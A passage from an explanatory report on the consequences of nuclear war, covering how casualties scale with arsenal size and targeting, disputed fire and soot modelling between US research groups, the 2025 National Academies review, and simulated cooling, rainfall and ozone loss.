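| US nuclear forces in the 1980s (Daugherty and colleagues) | about 3,000, mostly 200 to 500 kt | 13 to 34 million | 4,000 to 11,000 |
| New Chinese silos (Philippe and Stepanov) | 540 of 300 kt | 4.6 million on average | 8,500 |
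| US silos (Scientific American) | 450 of 800 kt | 1.4 million on average | 3,100 |

### Why halving an arsenal would not halve the deaths

The largest cities hold so many people that the first few hundred warheads aimed at cities would cause most of the deaths. A simple model that shows this effect assumes that a city's population is inversely proportional to its rank, so the second-largest city has half as many people as the largest and the third-largest has a third as many. It also assumes that each warhead hits a different city, starting with the largest, and kills the same share of each city's people.

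Total deaths are then proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, where N is the number of warheads. This sum is 8.87 for 4,000 warheads and 8.18 for 2,000, so halving the arsenal reduces deaths by only about 8 percent, because the remaining warheads would still hit the 2,000 largest cities. Even 100 warheads would cause 58 percent as many deaths as 4,000.

The model exaggerates the effect in one respect, because a 100-kiloton warhead could kill most of the people in a small town but only a fraction of those in a city of 20 million. If each of the 50 largest cities lost only as many people as the fiftieth, halving the arsenal from 4,000 to 2,000 would reduce deaths by about 13 percent. The model also assumes that every warhead reaches its target. A planner with thousands of warheads would be more likely to aim several at each big city, as in Plan A, than to attack thousands of small towns.

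Toon and colleagues' results show the same pattern in real population data, though less strongly, with deaths per bomb falling steadily from the most crowded district to the fiftieth. By their formulas, the first 25 of 50 bombs cause 62 percent of the deaths in China, 67 percent in the United States and 71 percent in Pakistan. Halving the number of bombs would therefore reduce deaths by 29 to 38 percent. The reduction is larger than in the simple model because the attack is much smaller and one big city can contain many of the targets.

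Counterforce attacks are different because fallout from hitting silos depends on the total fission yield that explodes near the ground. Halving the number of warheads would therefore probably come much closer to halving the deaths. Removing silos would help by reducing both one side's arsenal and the number of targets the other side had to hit. But if planners dropped remote silos from their target lists and kept bases and command posts near cities, a much smaller attack could still kill millions.

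The world's arsenals have shrunk by more than four fifths since 1986, but the possible number of direct deaths has fallen by much less. If a large war included attacks on cities, even arsenals of a few hundred warheads could kill tens of millions of people.

### What the calculations leave out

Most of these studies count only the direct effects of the explosions and, in some cases, fallout. They do not model what would happen to survivors, injured or not, once hospitals, water and power failed. The Hiroshima death rates do include people who died for lack of care, but an attack on dozens of cities would leave even less help for the wounded. Uninjured survivors would face dirty water, broken sewers and crowded shelters, where epidemics could spread. Daugherty and colleagues thought that exposure, starvation and disease could kill as many people as the direct effects, or more. The Office of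 Technology Assessment advised readers to use its figures to compare attacks, since most of the factors it left out would make the real toll higher.

Evacuation and shelter could lower the toll. Earlier US government estimates for a full-scale attack ranged from 20 to 160 million casualties, largely because of different assumptions about both. Toon and colleagues assumed neither, because nobody has ever evacuated a megacity quickly and few megacities have suitable shelters. Evacuation might be possible if a crisis built up over days, but not in the half hour or so that a long-range missile takes to arrive.

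Shelter from fallout is more practical. A wooden house reduces the dose to about 40 percent of the outdoor dose, a brick house to about 20 percent, and a basement to between 5 and 10 percent, but only while people stay inside. Daugherty and colleagues calculated that someone who spent two days in a perfect shelter and then went out for only two hours a day would still receive about a twentieth of the outdoor dose.

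The best advice also depends on location. A basement could save someone 200 kilometres downwind of a silo field, but in a burning city it could fill with carbon monoxide. German medical teams attributed up to 80 percent of deaths and injuries in some wartime fire raids to this gas, and many of the victims were in shelters.

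## Fire modelling: how much soot would reach the stratosphere

Every forecast of nuclear winter starts with an estimate of how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Nobody has measured this for a burning city. Three groups have studied nearly the same war, in which India and Pakistan explode 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, and their estimates range from almost no soot to about 5 Tg.

### The calculation

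The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is the product of five numbers:

soot aloft = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per unit of fuel burned × share of the soot that rises above the rain

Suppose 100 fires each burn 13 square kilometres, about the area that burned in Hiroshima. They consume 200 kilograms of fuel per square metre, and 2 percent of the burned fuel turns into soot.

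1. The fires cover 1,300 square kilometres, or 13 trillion square centimetres.
2. At 20 grams per square centimetre, they burn 260 Tg of fuel.
3. At 2 percent, the fuel produces 5.2 Tg of soot.

If the fires burned only 1 gram per square centimetre, the same steps would give 13 Tg of fuel and 0.26 Tg of soot. Rain would remove some of the soot in both cases. Because the formula multiplies its terms, moderate errors in several of them can produce a very large error in the result.

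### The published values

The illustration is close to what Toon and colleagues assumed in 2007 for the war between India and Pakistan. The table compares their values with others that the National Academies committee collected.

| Quantity | Toon and colleagues | Values in the National Academies review |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each fire | 13 km² | 11.7 km² for the Hiroshima firestorm |
| Fuel per cm² | 35 g in India, 28 g in Pakistan, 12 g in the United States (crowded districts) | 1.4 to 2.1 g for US cities as a whole; 3.9 g for Hiroshima; 15 to 20 g for Hamburg |
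| Share of fuel burned | 100% | 19 to 75% in earlier studies of cities; nearly all in a firestorm |
| Soot per kg of fuel | about 20 g | 7.7 g for buildings; 0.5 g for forests |
| Share left after rain | 80% | No agreed value |

Fuel is the most disputed of these quantities. Toon and colleagues had no inventories of buildings in Indian or Pakistani cities, so they assumed that fuel increases in proportion to population. They used 11 tonnes per person, an average for the developed world around 1980. *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (Toon, Robock and Turco, Physics Today, 2008) later added a constant 0.8 grams per square centimetre for fuel present regardless of population. Population is a rough guide to fuel at best. A survey of Washington, D.C., cited by the National Academies committee, found between 3 and 38 tonnes per person, depending on land use.

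Toon and colleagues also estimated, from car ownership, household waste and similar data, that cities in poorer countries have a third to a half as much fuel per person as cities in rich ones. Their soot totals, 3.7 Tg from 50 fires in India and 2.9 Tg from 50 in Pakistan, do not include this reduction. Including it would lower the combined total from 6.6 Tg to between 2.2 and 3.3 Tg. Most later studies use 5 Tg, which lies between these estimates.

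The share of fuel that becomes soot depends on what burns. Toon and colleagues assumed that it is 1 percent by mass for wood, 6 percent for petroleum products, 8 percent for plastics and 10 percent for asphalt roofing. Wood makes up 83 percent of the fuel in their mixture but produces only about 40 percent of the soot. The lower figure for buildings comes mainly from experimental fires in enclosed spaces, which gave widely varying results, so it may not apply to a burning city either.

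Toon and colleagues acknowledged that complete burning and 80 percent of the soot surviving rain are upper limits. If only half the fuel in the illustration burned, and it produced as much soot per kilogram as the test buildings did, the 5.2 Tg would fall to about 1 Tg before rain removed any.

### Rutgers and Colorado: soot that keeps rising

Most studies of nuclear winter since 2007 come from groups around Brian Toon at the University of Colorado and Alan Robock at Rutgers. They argue that the fire's heat does not have to carry a city's soot all the way to the stratosphere.

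A 15-kiloton mushroom cloud rises only about 6 kilometres and has drifted away by the time the fires reach full strength, so it is mainly the heat of the fires that lifts the soot. Toon and colleagues calculated that the Hiroshima fires released more than 1,000 times as much energy as the bomb released as heat. They assumed 16 grams of fuel per square centimetre, but the committee's figure of 3.9 grams would reduce the ratio to about 300.

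Even so, they expected smoke from fires of this size to stop in the upper troposphere, the top of the layer where weather happens. In the simulations they reviewed, smoke rose deep into the stratosphere only when a fire was more than about 10 kilometres across. A 100-kiloton warhead could start a fire nearly that wide, so today's strategic weapons might send more soot directly into the stratosphere if enough of the area were densely built.

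Soot absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which would rise and carry the soot into the stratosphere. Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, tested this by placing 5 Tg of soot in the upper troposphere of a climate model, at 30 degrees north, on 15 May. The soot rose almost to the top of the stratosphere. The amount took six years to fall to about 37 percent of its starting value, compared with one year for volcanic particles and one week for particles in the troposphere. The average surface temperature fell by 1.25°C.

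Robock and colleagues chose the amount and height of the soot instead of simulating the fires. Their experiment therefore shows what 5 Tg of soot would do once it was about 10 kilometres up, but not whether the fires would lift that much soot to that height.

### Los Alamos: soot that stays low

Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues did simulate the fires in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). They worked mainly at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons. They modelled the same war's fireball, the spread of fire through a city and the smoke's effect on the climate.

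The simulated fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, and the weather soon removed it. The effects on global temperature were much smaller than in earlier studies and were statistically significant only for the first five years. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

The same team also ran its climate model with 5 Tg of soot placed between 9 and 13 kilometres, and the results resembled those of the earlier studies. The two groups therefore agree fairly well about what high-altitude soot would do, but disagree about how much soot the fires would send that high.

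Their fires differ much more than their soot totals of 3.7 Tg and 5 Tg do. According to the National Academies committee, the Los Alamos team assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot, a soot factor of 100 percent, so 3.7 Tg of soot came from about 3.7 Tg of fuel. Spread over 1,300 square kilometres, that is roughly 0.3 grams of fuel per square centimetre, about a seventieth of the amount in the illustration. With a soot factor of 2 percent, the same fuel would yield 0.07 Tg of soot. The committee concluded that realistic soot factors would have made the climate effect in this study negligible.

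### The comment and the reply

Robock and several co-workers published a critical comment in 2019. Reisner, Koo and colleagues listed the objections and answered each one in their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019).

| Objection | Los Alamos reply |
|---|---|
| The simulated city held too little fuel. | They ran more simulations, with a range of fuel loads. |
| The surface winds were too strong. | The winds were 2.4 metres per second, below the limit for a firestorm. |
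| The model left out the heat that water vapour releases when it forms clouds. | They agreed that this needs more research. |
| The simulation was too short. | Most of the soot that can reach the upper atmosphere comes from the period they simulated. |

The reply on wind is sound. The usual criteria for a firestorm, which come from the fires of the Second World War, are:

- at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre
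- at least half of the buildings on fire at once
- surface wind below 3.6 metres per second
- a burning area of more than 1.3 square kilometres

The reply on duration is weaker, because a model that stopped before the fire reached full strength would miss the smoke most likely to rise high. In Hiroshima the violent phase of the fire began almost three hours after the explosion and lasted about four hours, and the Hamburg fire peaked two to three hours after the bombing.

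Reisner and colleagues conceded that no firestorm formed in their original simulation, but argued that one is unlikely in the dense centres of Indian and Pakistani cities because concrete buildings dominate there. Toon and colleagues had already considered modern concrete buildings and concluded that most of the fuel is in their contents. Surveys of Indian offices found about as much fuel per floor as in British ones. However, collapsing concrete could bury those contents, and the simulated fires in the Los Alamos model were much weaker when it included rubble. No experiment has shown how a rubble-covered city burns, so neither side can prove its case on this point.

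In *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, Jehn (2026) repeats a complaint by Robock's group that the Los Alamos data and code are hard to obtain, which prevents independent researchers from reproducing the results. He also reports criticism that the Rutgers group's assumptions are too pessimistic, and points out that many climate studies of nuclear war reuse the same modelling data. Agreement among those studies is therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests.

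### Livermore: the result depends on the target

Lawrence Livermore, the other main US weapons design laboratory, tested how much the fuel matters. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues simulated the smoke plumes of individual fires in a weather model, then put the soot into a global climate model at the heights it had reached.

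When the simulated fires burned 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, the soot stayed in the troposphere and soon disappeared, with no effect on the global climate. When 100 simultaneous fires resembling the great city fires of the past burned 16 grams per square centimetre, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface, by 1 to 1.5°C according to the news site ZME Science. The soot blocked sunlight for about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations.

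The amount of fuel therefore affects the outcome in two ways. In the formula, 1 gram produces a sixteenth as much soot as 16 grams. A fire with less fuel also releases less heat, so its smoke does not rise as high. As a result, the effect on the climate can disappear completely even though soot falls only in proportion to fuel.

The abstract of the study gives no result between 1 and 16 grams, and many real targets probably lie in that range. The average US city, at 1.4 to 2.1 grams, is close to the lower case. For a dense South Asian district, a rough estimate can start from a survey of homes in Kanpur, India, which found about 3 grams of fuel per square centimetre of floor. If five-storey blocks covered half the ground, the district would hold about 7.5 grams per square centimetre of ground, enough to meet the fuel criterion for a firestorm but less than half of Livermore's upper case.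 Shops, warehouses and vehicles would add fuel, and rubble would cover some of it. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), a comparison of the competing studies, also notes the shortage of data on fuel in the cities of developing countries.

The US National Nuclear Security Administration sponsored both laboratories' studies. Both found that fires with little fuel would have little effect. But Livermore's upper-end case supports the Rutgers group's central claim that firestorms in dense cities could cool the world.

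### Evidence from real smoke

Observations of wildfires have confirmed that smoke can reach the stratosphere and keep rising there. A forest fire near Chisholm, Alberta, put smoke directly into the lower stratosphere in 2001, although researchers who simulated it attributed this partly to unusual weather. Researchers found smoke deep in the stratosphere over Florida a few days after fires in Canada. Both weapons laboratories cite a 2019 *Science* paper in which Yu, Toon and colleagues found that black carbon lifted wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere, where it formed a persistent plume.

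Most wildfire smoke does not reach the stratosphere. One large Canadian fire released energy about as fast as the Hiroshima firestorm, but spread over more than 50 times the area, and its smoke rose to an altitude of only about 5 kilometres. The committee cites estimates that all the world's wildfires together emit between 1.9 and 3.9 Tg of soot a year. This is close to the total in the India–Pakistan studies, but it causes no nuclear winter because nearly all of it stays in the troposphere.

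City smoke would probably be darker than forest smoke. Forest fires emit about twelve times as much organic carbon as soot, and organic carbon absorbs little sunlight. In tests, burning buildings emitted more than four times as much soot as organic carbon. Darker smoke would absorb more sunlight and rise faster, so city smoke may climb higher than wildfire smoke does.

The lack of recorded global cooling after German and Japanese cities burned in the Second World War does not disprove the theory. Toon and colleagues estimated that the fires in Hamburg, Dresden, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki together put at most about 5 percent as much smoke into the stratosphere as the 100 fires they modelled would. Scientists in 1945 had no instruments that could have detected so thin a layer. The Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991 are also a poor comparison. Each well released about 300 megawatts, compared with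 some 2 million megawatts for the Hiroshima fire, so the smoke stayed near the ground.

### Moisture and rain

As a smoke plume rises and cools, its water vapour condenses into clouds and releases latent heat, which pushes the plume higher. The same clouds can also produce rain that washes the soot out, as the "black rain" after the atomic bombings did.

The Los Alamos study left out latent heat, so its plumes were probably too low. Jehn lists a 2022 paper by Tarshish and Romps as one of the main references on how latent heat enables soot to reach the stratosphere.

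Toon and colleagues based their 80 percent survival rate on forest fires. Smoke contains so many particles that a cloud's water spreads among droplets too small to fall as rain. Measurements in low clouds above fires showed that almost no smoke had been removed. But smoke that had passed through tropical storms far from its source had lost most of its particles. For most of the soot to survive, it would therefore have to rise out of the weather layer before storms reached it.

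The National Academies committee calls the removal of soot by rain "a major unknown" and found that most models of rising smoke cannot represent it or the clouds that cause it. Leaving water out of the models could make their soot estimates either too high or too low, because water has opposing effects on how much soot reaches the stratosphere.

### How many warheads, and how many on cities

In June 2025 the National Academies published the most thorough review of the subject so far. The committee examined government models of smoke from nuclear explosions in a classified phase and reviewed the published science in an unclassified one. It proposed four scenarios for other researchers to model, but ran no models itself and did not estimate how much soot or cooling any particular war would cause. Its mandate excluded radioactive fallout.

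| Warheads exploded | Type of war | In or next to cities | Elsewhere | Yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | United States and Russia | 400 | 1,600 | 100 to 1,000 kt |
| 400 | United States and China | 180 | 220 | 100 to 1,000 kt |
| 150 | India and Pakistan | 20 | 130 | 20 kt |
| 1 | A demonstration of resolve | 0 | 1 | 20 kt |

The committee criticised earlier studies that assumed each side would use its whole arsenal, and judged that about half was more likely. It gave several reasons:

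- Some warheads would be in reserve, and some missiles, submarines and aircraft would be under repair.
- Enemy attacks and defences would destroy some weapons, and others would fail.
- Governments would probably escalate in steps, and the war might stop before they had used everything.

For the largest war, the committee took half of the strategic warheads that New START allowed each side to deploy and added 500 non-strategic ones. The total is about a quarter of the roughly 8,100 usable warheads the two countries now have. Most of the others are in storage, so the scenario fits a war that ends quickly better than one in which both sides have time to load their reserves. The committee warns that the true number in any of these wars could be more than twice as high or less than half as high.

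The choice of targets matters even more for soot. The committee assumed that most warheads would hit military sites, most of them outside urban areas. In its India–Pakistan scenario, only 20 of 150 warheads explode in or near cities, whereas Toon and colleagues aimed all 100 of theirs at the most crowded districts. At their average of 0.066 Tg per fire, 20 city fires would produce about 1.3 Tg of soot, roughly a quarter of the standard 5 Tg.

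### Does the 150 Tg case still fit?

Studies of a war between the United States and Russia usually assume 150 Tg of soot. In *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (2019), Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues used that amount in two climate models, and the average surface temperature fell by more than 8°C in both.

The number of warheads is not the main problem with this figure. Toon, Robock and Turco estimated in 2008 that 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each, the most that the Moscow Treaty allowed the United States and Russia together, would produce 180 Tg of soot, or 0.041 Tg per warhead. The two countries now have about 3,470 deployed strategic warheads, which would produce about 142 Tg at the same rate.

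The targets are harder to justify. The 2008 scenario causes 770 million casualties, which is possible only if the warheads fall mainly on cities. Based on Toon and colleagues' 2007 values, fires would need to consume about 9,100 Tg of fuel to leave 150 Tg of soot after rain removes some of it. That is everything flammable that belongs to some 830 million people, or about four fifths of the fuel they attributed to the developed world in 1980.

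An older estimate is much lower. Small calculated in 1989 that an attack on 4,300 US targets with 3,000 megatons would burn about half of the country's urban and suburban land but produce 37 Tg of smoke, only part of it soot.

In the committee's large-war scenario, 400 warheads explode in or near cities, within the range of 300 to 600 aimed at cities and economic centres in the Plan A simulation. Scaling down the 2008 estimate by the number of warheads gives about 16 Tg of soot. Scaling by total yield gives about 36 Tg, because some warheads are larger than 100 kilotons. With the lower soot factor from tests on buildings, the range would be 6 to 14 Tg. These figures are rough and could be too low if planners chose the densest districts.

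The 150 Tg case is therefore best treated as close to the worst outcome possible with today's deployed forces. It requires nearly every deployed strategic warhead to explode over a city, almost all the fuel there to burn, and most of the soot to avoid being washed out by rain. A war that produced tens of teragrams of soot would require much less extreme assumptions, and could still put several times as much into the atmosphere as the 5 Tg case.

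### Where the committee wants more evidence

The committee considers knowledge of the climate system relatively solid. It found greater uncertainty about fires and emissions, and about how people would behave, both during the war and afterwards. Among the problems with fires, it singled out three:

- Researchers know much less about the fuel in cities than about the fuel in forests.
- Nobody knows how rubble or firefighting would affect the spread of a nuclear fire.
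- Many climate studies assume that every explosion starts a mass fire, which the committee considers unlikely.

Most of these criticisms suggest that past studies overestimated the soot. The committee concluded that gaps in data and modelling prevent precise predictions for any particular war, but it did not reject nuclear winter.

Its main recommendation is a set of model comparison projects like those climate scientists use to study global warming. Several teams would run their own models with the same inputs, so any differences in the results would come from the models. Separate projects would cover fuel, fire spread, smoke composition and plume height, and each would pass a range of plausible values to the next. Climate modellers could then test a series of soot amounts and heights instead of one standard case.

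The committee also asked the National Nuclear Security Administration to coordinate better maps of urban fuel and to convene experts on realistic war scenarios that include both urban and other targets. In February 2026 Jehn wrote that no model comparison project for nuclear winter existed. He said estimates of how well modern cities would burn ranged from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed".

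## Climate simulations: cooling, darkness and ozone loss

Most climate studies of nuclear war assume an amount of soot instead of simulating the fires that would produce it, so they do not address the dispute over how much soot would rise. The modellers place the soot roughly 10 kilometres up in a simulated atmosphere, run the simulation for ten years or more, and compare it with runs without soot.

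### How soot cools the surface

Soot heats the air around it and rises with that air, and winds then spread it. When Coupe and colleagues simulated soot released over the United States and Russia, it covered much of the Northern Hemisphere within a week and started to reach the Southern Hemisphere after two. Some of it rose as high as 80 kilometres. Soot comes down slowly, carried by air that sinks near the pole in winter, and particles that stick together grow heavier and fall faster. Soot also delays its own removal because it heats the stratosphere and cools the surface, which weakens the circulation that moves air through the stratosphere. Modellers usually define soot's lifetime as the time until about 37 percent remains.

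As soot accumulates in the stratosphere, each extra teragram blocks less sunlight, because it can absorb only the light that the rest of the soot lets through. The National Academies committee compared published simulations and found that each teragram reduces the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface by about 2.7 watts per square metre, up to a total of about 5 Tg. That rate cannot hold for much larger amounts, since 150 Tg would then block about 400 watts per square metre and the surface normally receives only about 160.

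Land cools much faster than the ocean because it stores less heat. The soil that responds to the weather stores about as much heat as 1 metre of seawater, while winds and currents mix roughly the top 70 metres of the ocean. Land adjusts to a loss of sunlight within a month, but the upper ocean takes about a decade. The world is coldest two to three years after it is darkest, and it stays cool after the sunlight returns because the ocean is still cold. The cooling also reinforces itself, because snow and sea ice spread and reflect more sunlight, and colder air holds less water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas.

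Rainfall drops because less water evaporates from a cold, dark surface. Studies of global warming suggest that rainfall changes by 3 to 7 percent for each degree of temperature change. Soot also warms the air above the ground, making it harder for moist surface air to rise and form rain clouds. Monsoons weaken especially sharply because they depend on land being warmer than the sea in summer.

### The first nuclear winter studies

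In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that smoke from burning forests would darken the sky for weeks after a nuclear war. In 1983 Richard Turco and colleagues published the first climate calculations, which added smoke from cities and assumed a war fought with the superpowers' Cold War arsenals. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it could not simulate how winds would spread the smoke. Also in 1983, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov in Moscow ran a three-dimensional model and found that the continents would cool sharply even with the oceans moderating the effect.

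These early models either fixed the height of the smoke or simulated only the lower part of the atmosphere, so the smoke disappeared too soon. Some runs were also very short, and one 1988 study covered only 30 days. In 2007 Robock and colleagues used ModelE, a NASA climate model that extended to a height of 80 kilometres and included a full ocean. The soot in their simulations lasted much longer than in the older studies, so a much smaller war could have global effects.

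### A war between India and Pakistan: 5 Tg

In the 2007 simulation, which cooled the world by 1.25°C, sunlight at the surface fell by up to 15 watts per square metre, about a tenth, and was still down by 7 watts per square metre after five years. Rainfall decreased by about 10 percent. When the simulation ended after ten years, the world was still 0.5°C colder than normal.

Mills, Toon and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, repeated the experiment with WACCM, a model that covers the atmosphere up to about 140 kilometres and simulates ozone chemistry. They simulated 26 years three times with the soot and three times without. Rain removed 28 percent of the soot in the first months, whereas it had removed hardly any in ModelE. The remaining 3.6 Tg rose higher than in ModelE and had a lifetime of 8.7 years, compared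 with 6.

The cooling reached 1.6°C in the fifth year, roughly as much as the world has warmed since the 1800s. It was still about 1.1°C after a decade and 0.25 to 0.5°C after more than 20 years, when sunlight was back to normal. The top 100 metres of the ocean stayed more than 0.5°C colder for 12 years, and Antarctic sea ice covered 20 to 75 percent more area at its peak. Most of North America, Europe and Asia had summers 1 to 4°C cooler and winters 2.5 to 6°C cooler. Global rainfall fell by at most 9 percent, but parts of the Asian monsoon region lost 20 to 80 percent.

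For small amounts of soot, the National Academies committee suggests a rule of thumb of 0.27°C of peak cooling per teragram (Tg). The 20 city fires in its India–Pakistan scenario might produce about 1.3 Tg, which would cool the world by about 0.35°C. The cooling would be similar to that from a large volcanic eruption but would last longer.

### A war between the United States and Russia: 150 Tg

Coupe and colleagues compared a newer version of WACCM with the 2007 results from ModelE for the 150 Tg case. In the new version, soot particles could stick together, and their average radius grew from about 0.1 micrometres to more than 1. Larger particles fall faster, so the soot's lifetime was 3.5 years instead of 4.6. But the first years were colder than in ModelE, partly because its particles absorbed less light than those in the new version of WACCM.

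| Simulation | Soot | Peak cooling | Peak loss of sunlight | Peak loss of rain | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robock and colleagues, ModelE | 5 Tg | 1.25°C | about 10% | about 10% | 0.5°C colder after 10 years |
| Mills and colleagues, WACCM | 5 Tg | 1.6°C | 8% | 9% | slightly colder after 26 years |
| Coupe and colleagues, ModelE | 150 Tg | about 9°C | 60–70% | 47% | 19 Tg of soot left after 10 years |
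| Coupe and colleagues, WACCM | 150 Tg | about 9.5°C | 60–70% | 58% | 0.5 to 1°C colder for up to 15 years |

The sunlight figures for 150 Tg are averages over the first six months. In WACCM, sunlight stayed below 40 percent of normal for three years. Parts of the polar regions received less than 5 percent of their usual light in the first summer.

The interiors of North America and Eurasia were at least 20°C colder than normal for up to three summers. In the second summer, average temperatures were below freezing as far south as northern Texas. In Iowa, the nightly minimum rose above freezing only once in two years. The Asian summer monsoon collapsed and did not return for at least seven years. Parts of the Arctic and northern Europe had milder winters than usual at first, because stronger westerly winds brought in Atlantic air, but the Arctic stayed below freezing.

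### A war at the Ukraine–Russia border

*Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* (Ranjithkumar, Mayne and colleagues, 2026) simulates the smaller war further north, with 100 explosions of 15 kilotons near the Ukraine–Russia border. It uses the UK Earth System Model, which was developed independently of the American models. According to the abstract, the simulated war puts 5 Tg of soot into the stratosphere.

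The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a simulation in which the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, with drops of around 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States. Rainfall over mid-latitude farmland fell by about 40 percent, the tropical rain belt moved 2 to 6 degrees south, and the climate effects lasted about six years. Mills and colleagues simulated stronger cooling, with the whole world, including the slow-cooling Southern Hemisphere, 1.1°C colder in the first year.

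The 5 Tg soot figure is doubtful for Eastern Europe. The supplement to *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* gives a plausible range of 1.4 to 7.1 Tg, assuming that 4 percent of the burned fuel becomes soot. Toon and colleagues used half that share for cities in 2007, which would lower the range to 0.7 to 3.6 Tg, below the 5 Tg figure.

The Exeter team also estimated where long-lived radioactive material would land. They assumed that half of the caesium-137 and strontium-90 released into the air would stick to soot particles. About 40 percent of this material came down in the Southern Hemisphere, because the soot had spread around the world before it fell.

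The amounts were small, however. Ten years after the war, caesium-137 reached at most 10 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per square metre in the northern middle latitudes. Using the conversion factors in the supplement, this equals about 0.13 millisieverts of external radiation over 50 years, far less than the few millisieverts that nuclear testing added to the average person's exposure. But the war's total yield was only 1.5 megatons, so a war between the United States and Russia could spread a hundred times as much radioactive material.

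Fallout would be far more dangerous near the explosions. The team estimates that if all 100 bombs exploded at ground level, about 170,000 people without shelter could receive at least 5 sieverts within 48 hours, enough to kill about half of them or more. This estimate spaces the bombs evenly over a region averaging 49 people per square kilometre, while the soot estimate assumes that they burn 30 to 70 percent of the fuel in the region's cities. If the bombs hit cities, many more people could be exposed to fallout.

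### Ozone loss and ultraviolet light

Sunlight constantly creates the ozone that shields the surface from ultraviolet light, and chemical reactions destroy it. Hot soot reduces the amount of ozone because these reactions speed up at higher temperatures. In the 5 Tg simulation by Mills and colleagues, the stratosphere was more than 30°C warmer for five years. The heat also let up to 4.3 times as much water vapour into the lower stratosphere, where sunlight broke it into fragments that destroy ozone.

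In the simulation, the world lost 20 to 25 percent of its ozone from the second to the fifth year after the war, and still lacked 8 percent after ten years. Losses reached 30 to 40 percent in the middle latitudes. The UV index, which measures how strongly sunlight damages skin, rose to between 12 and 21 in June over the most populated parts of North America and southern Europe. The World Health Organization calls values above 11 extreme. Someone who burns in 10 minutes at an index of 10 would burn in just over 6 minutes at an index of 16.

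Other estimates of ozone loss from 5 Tg of soot range from about 12 to 40 percent. The lowest comes from *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion* (Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues, 2026), which used a newer version of WACCM. The highest comes from a 2025 study by Yook and colleagues that added reactions on smoke particles and the chlorine and bromine released by burning urban materials. Both studies used versions of WACCM, so differences in chemistry probably explain much of the gap, although the simulations by Zhuo and colleagues may also have had less soot high in the stratosphere.

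Wildfires provide some evidence from the real atmosphere. The Australian fires of 2019–20 put about 1 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere, and researchers attribute a 3 to 5 percent ozone loss over the southern middle latitudes to it. The National Academies committee multiplied this loss by five and concluded that 5 Tg could plausibly cause a 10 to 25 percent loss in the middle latitudes. That is below the figure from Mills and colleagues, but the committee expects larger losses if smoke from cities contains more black carbon than wildfire smoke and stays up longer.

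At first, 150 Tg of soot blocks the ultraviolet light that the damaged ozone layer would otherwise let through. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, used existing simulations in which UV-B, the type that causes most sunburn, fell by about 90 percent within six months. Later the soot thinned out while up to 75 percent of the ozone was missing, and by the eighth and ninth years UV-B was about 40 percent above normal.

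Xu and colleagues then estimated skin cancer deaths by applying known relationships between ultraviolet dose and cancer to the world's population in 2000.

| Simulation | Change in deaths by its end | Change over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg, earlier chemistry (15 years) | 5,300 more | 21,200 more |
| 5 Tg, updated chemistry (10 years) | 9,800 more | about 75,000 more |
| 150 Tg (15 years) | 8,500 fewer | 15,800 fewer |

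Skin cancer killed roughly 72,000 people in 2000, so even 75,000 extra deaths over a century would be an increase of only about 1 percent. The figures assume that people would not cover up or stay indoors more, which probably makes the toll for the 5 Tg war too high. They also ignore the war itself and famine, which would kill many people before they could get skin cancer, so the calculated fall in skin cancer deaths after a 150 Tg war is not a real benefit. Damage to crops and marine life could matter more than skin cancer, but the study did not estimate it.

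### How far to trust the simulations

Volcanic eruptions are the best real-world test of how the climate responds to a sudden loss of sunlight. Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption cooled the world by sending sulphur gases into the stratosphere, where they formed reflective particles. The climate model ModelE reproduces the one-year lifetime of such particles. Tambora, in Indonesia, erupted in 1815, and the next year New England had summer frosts and harvests failed in Europe. Models also reproduce the weaker monsoons and milder northern Eurasian winters observed after eruptions.

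The comparison is a poor guide to how long soot would last, because volcanic particles mostly reflect sunlight and so do not heat the air enough to rise far. Soot also blocks much more light for its weight. Pinatubo's 35 Tg of particles reduced sunlight at the surface by at most 4 watts per square metre, whereas 5 Tg of soot in ModelE reduced it by 15 watts, about 25 times as much per tonne.

Wildfire smoke is a better test of whether soot rises. In 2017 smoke from fires in British Columbia heated the surrounding air by about 7°C and climbed from 12 kilometres to more than 20 within weeks. But most of the smoke from Australian fires stayed below about 22 kilometres, probably because only 2.5 percent of it was black carbon. Nobody has observed several teragrams of nearly pure soot in the stratosphere.

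Most simulations also leave out the organic particles that fires produce along with soot. In the studies the committee reviewed, adding 15 Tg of organic matter to 5 Tg of soot increased the loss of sunlight in the first year by 20 percent in one model and 75 percent in another. The organic matter could also make particles clump and fall sooner.

Models agree fairly well on the peak cooling from 5 Tg of soot. The committee's average for models with a full ocean is 1.4 ± 0.2°C. That narrow range overstates the agreement, because all three studies behind it used WACCM. The similar peaks produced by ModelE and a Swiss model are stronger evidence. The models agree much less about duration, with the soot's lifetime ranging from two or three years in the model used at Livermore to about eight in WACCM.

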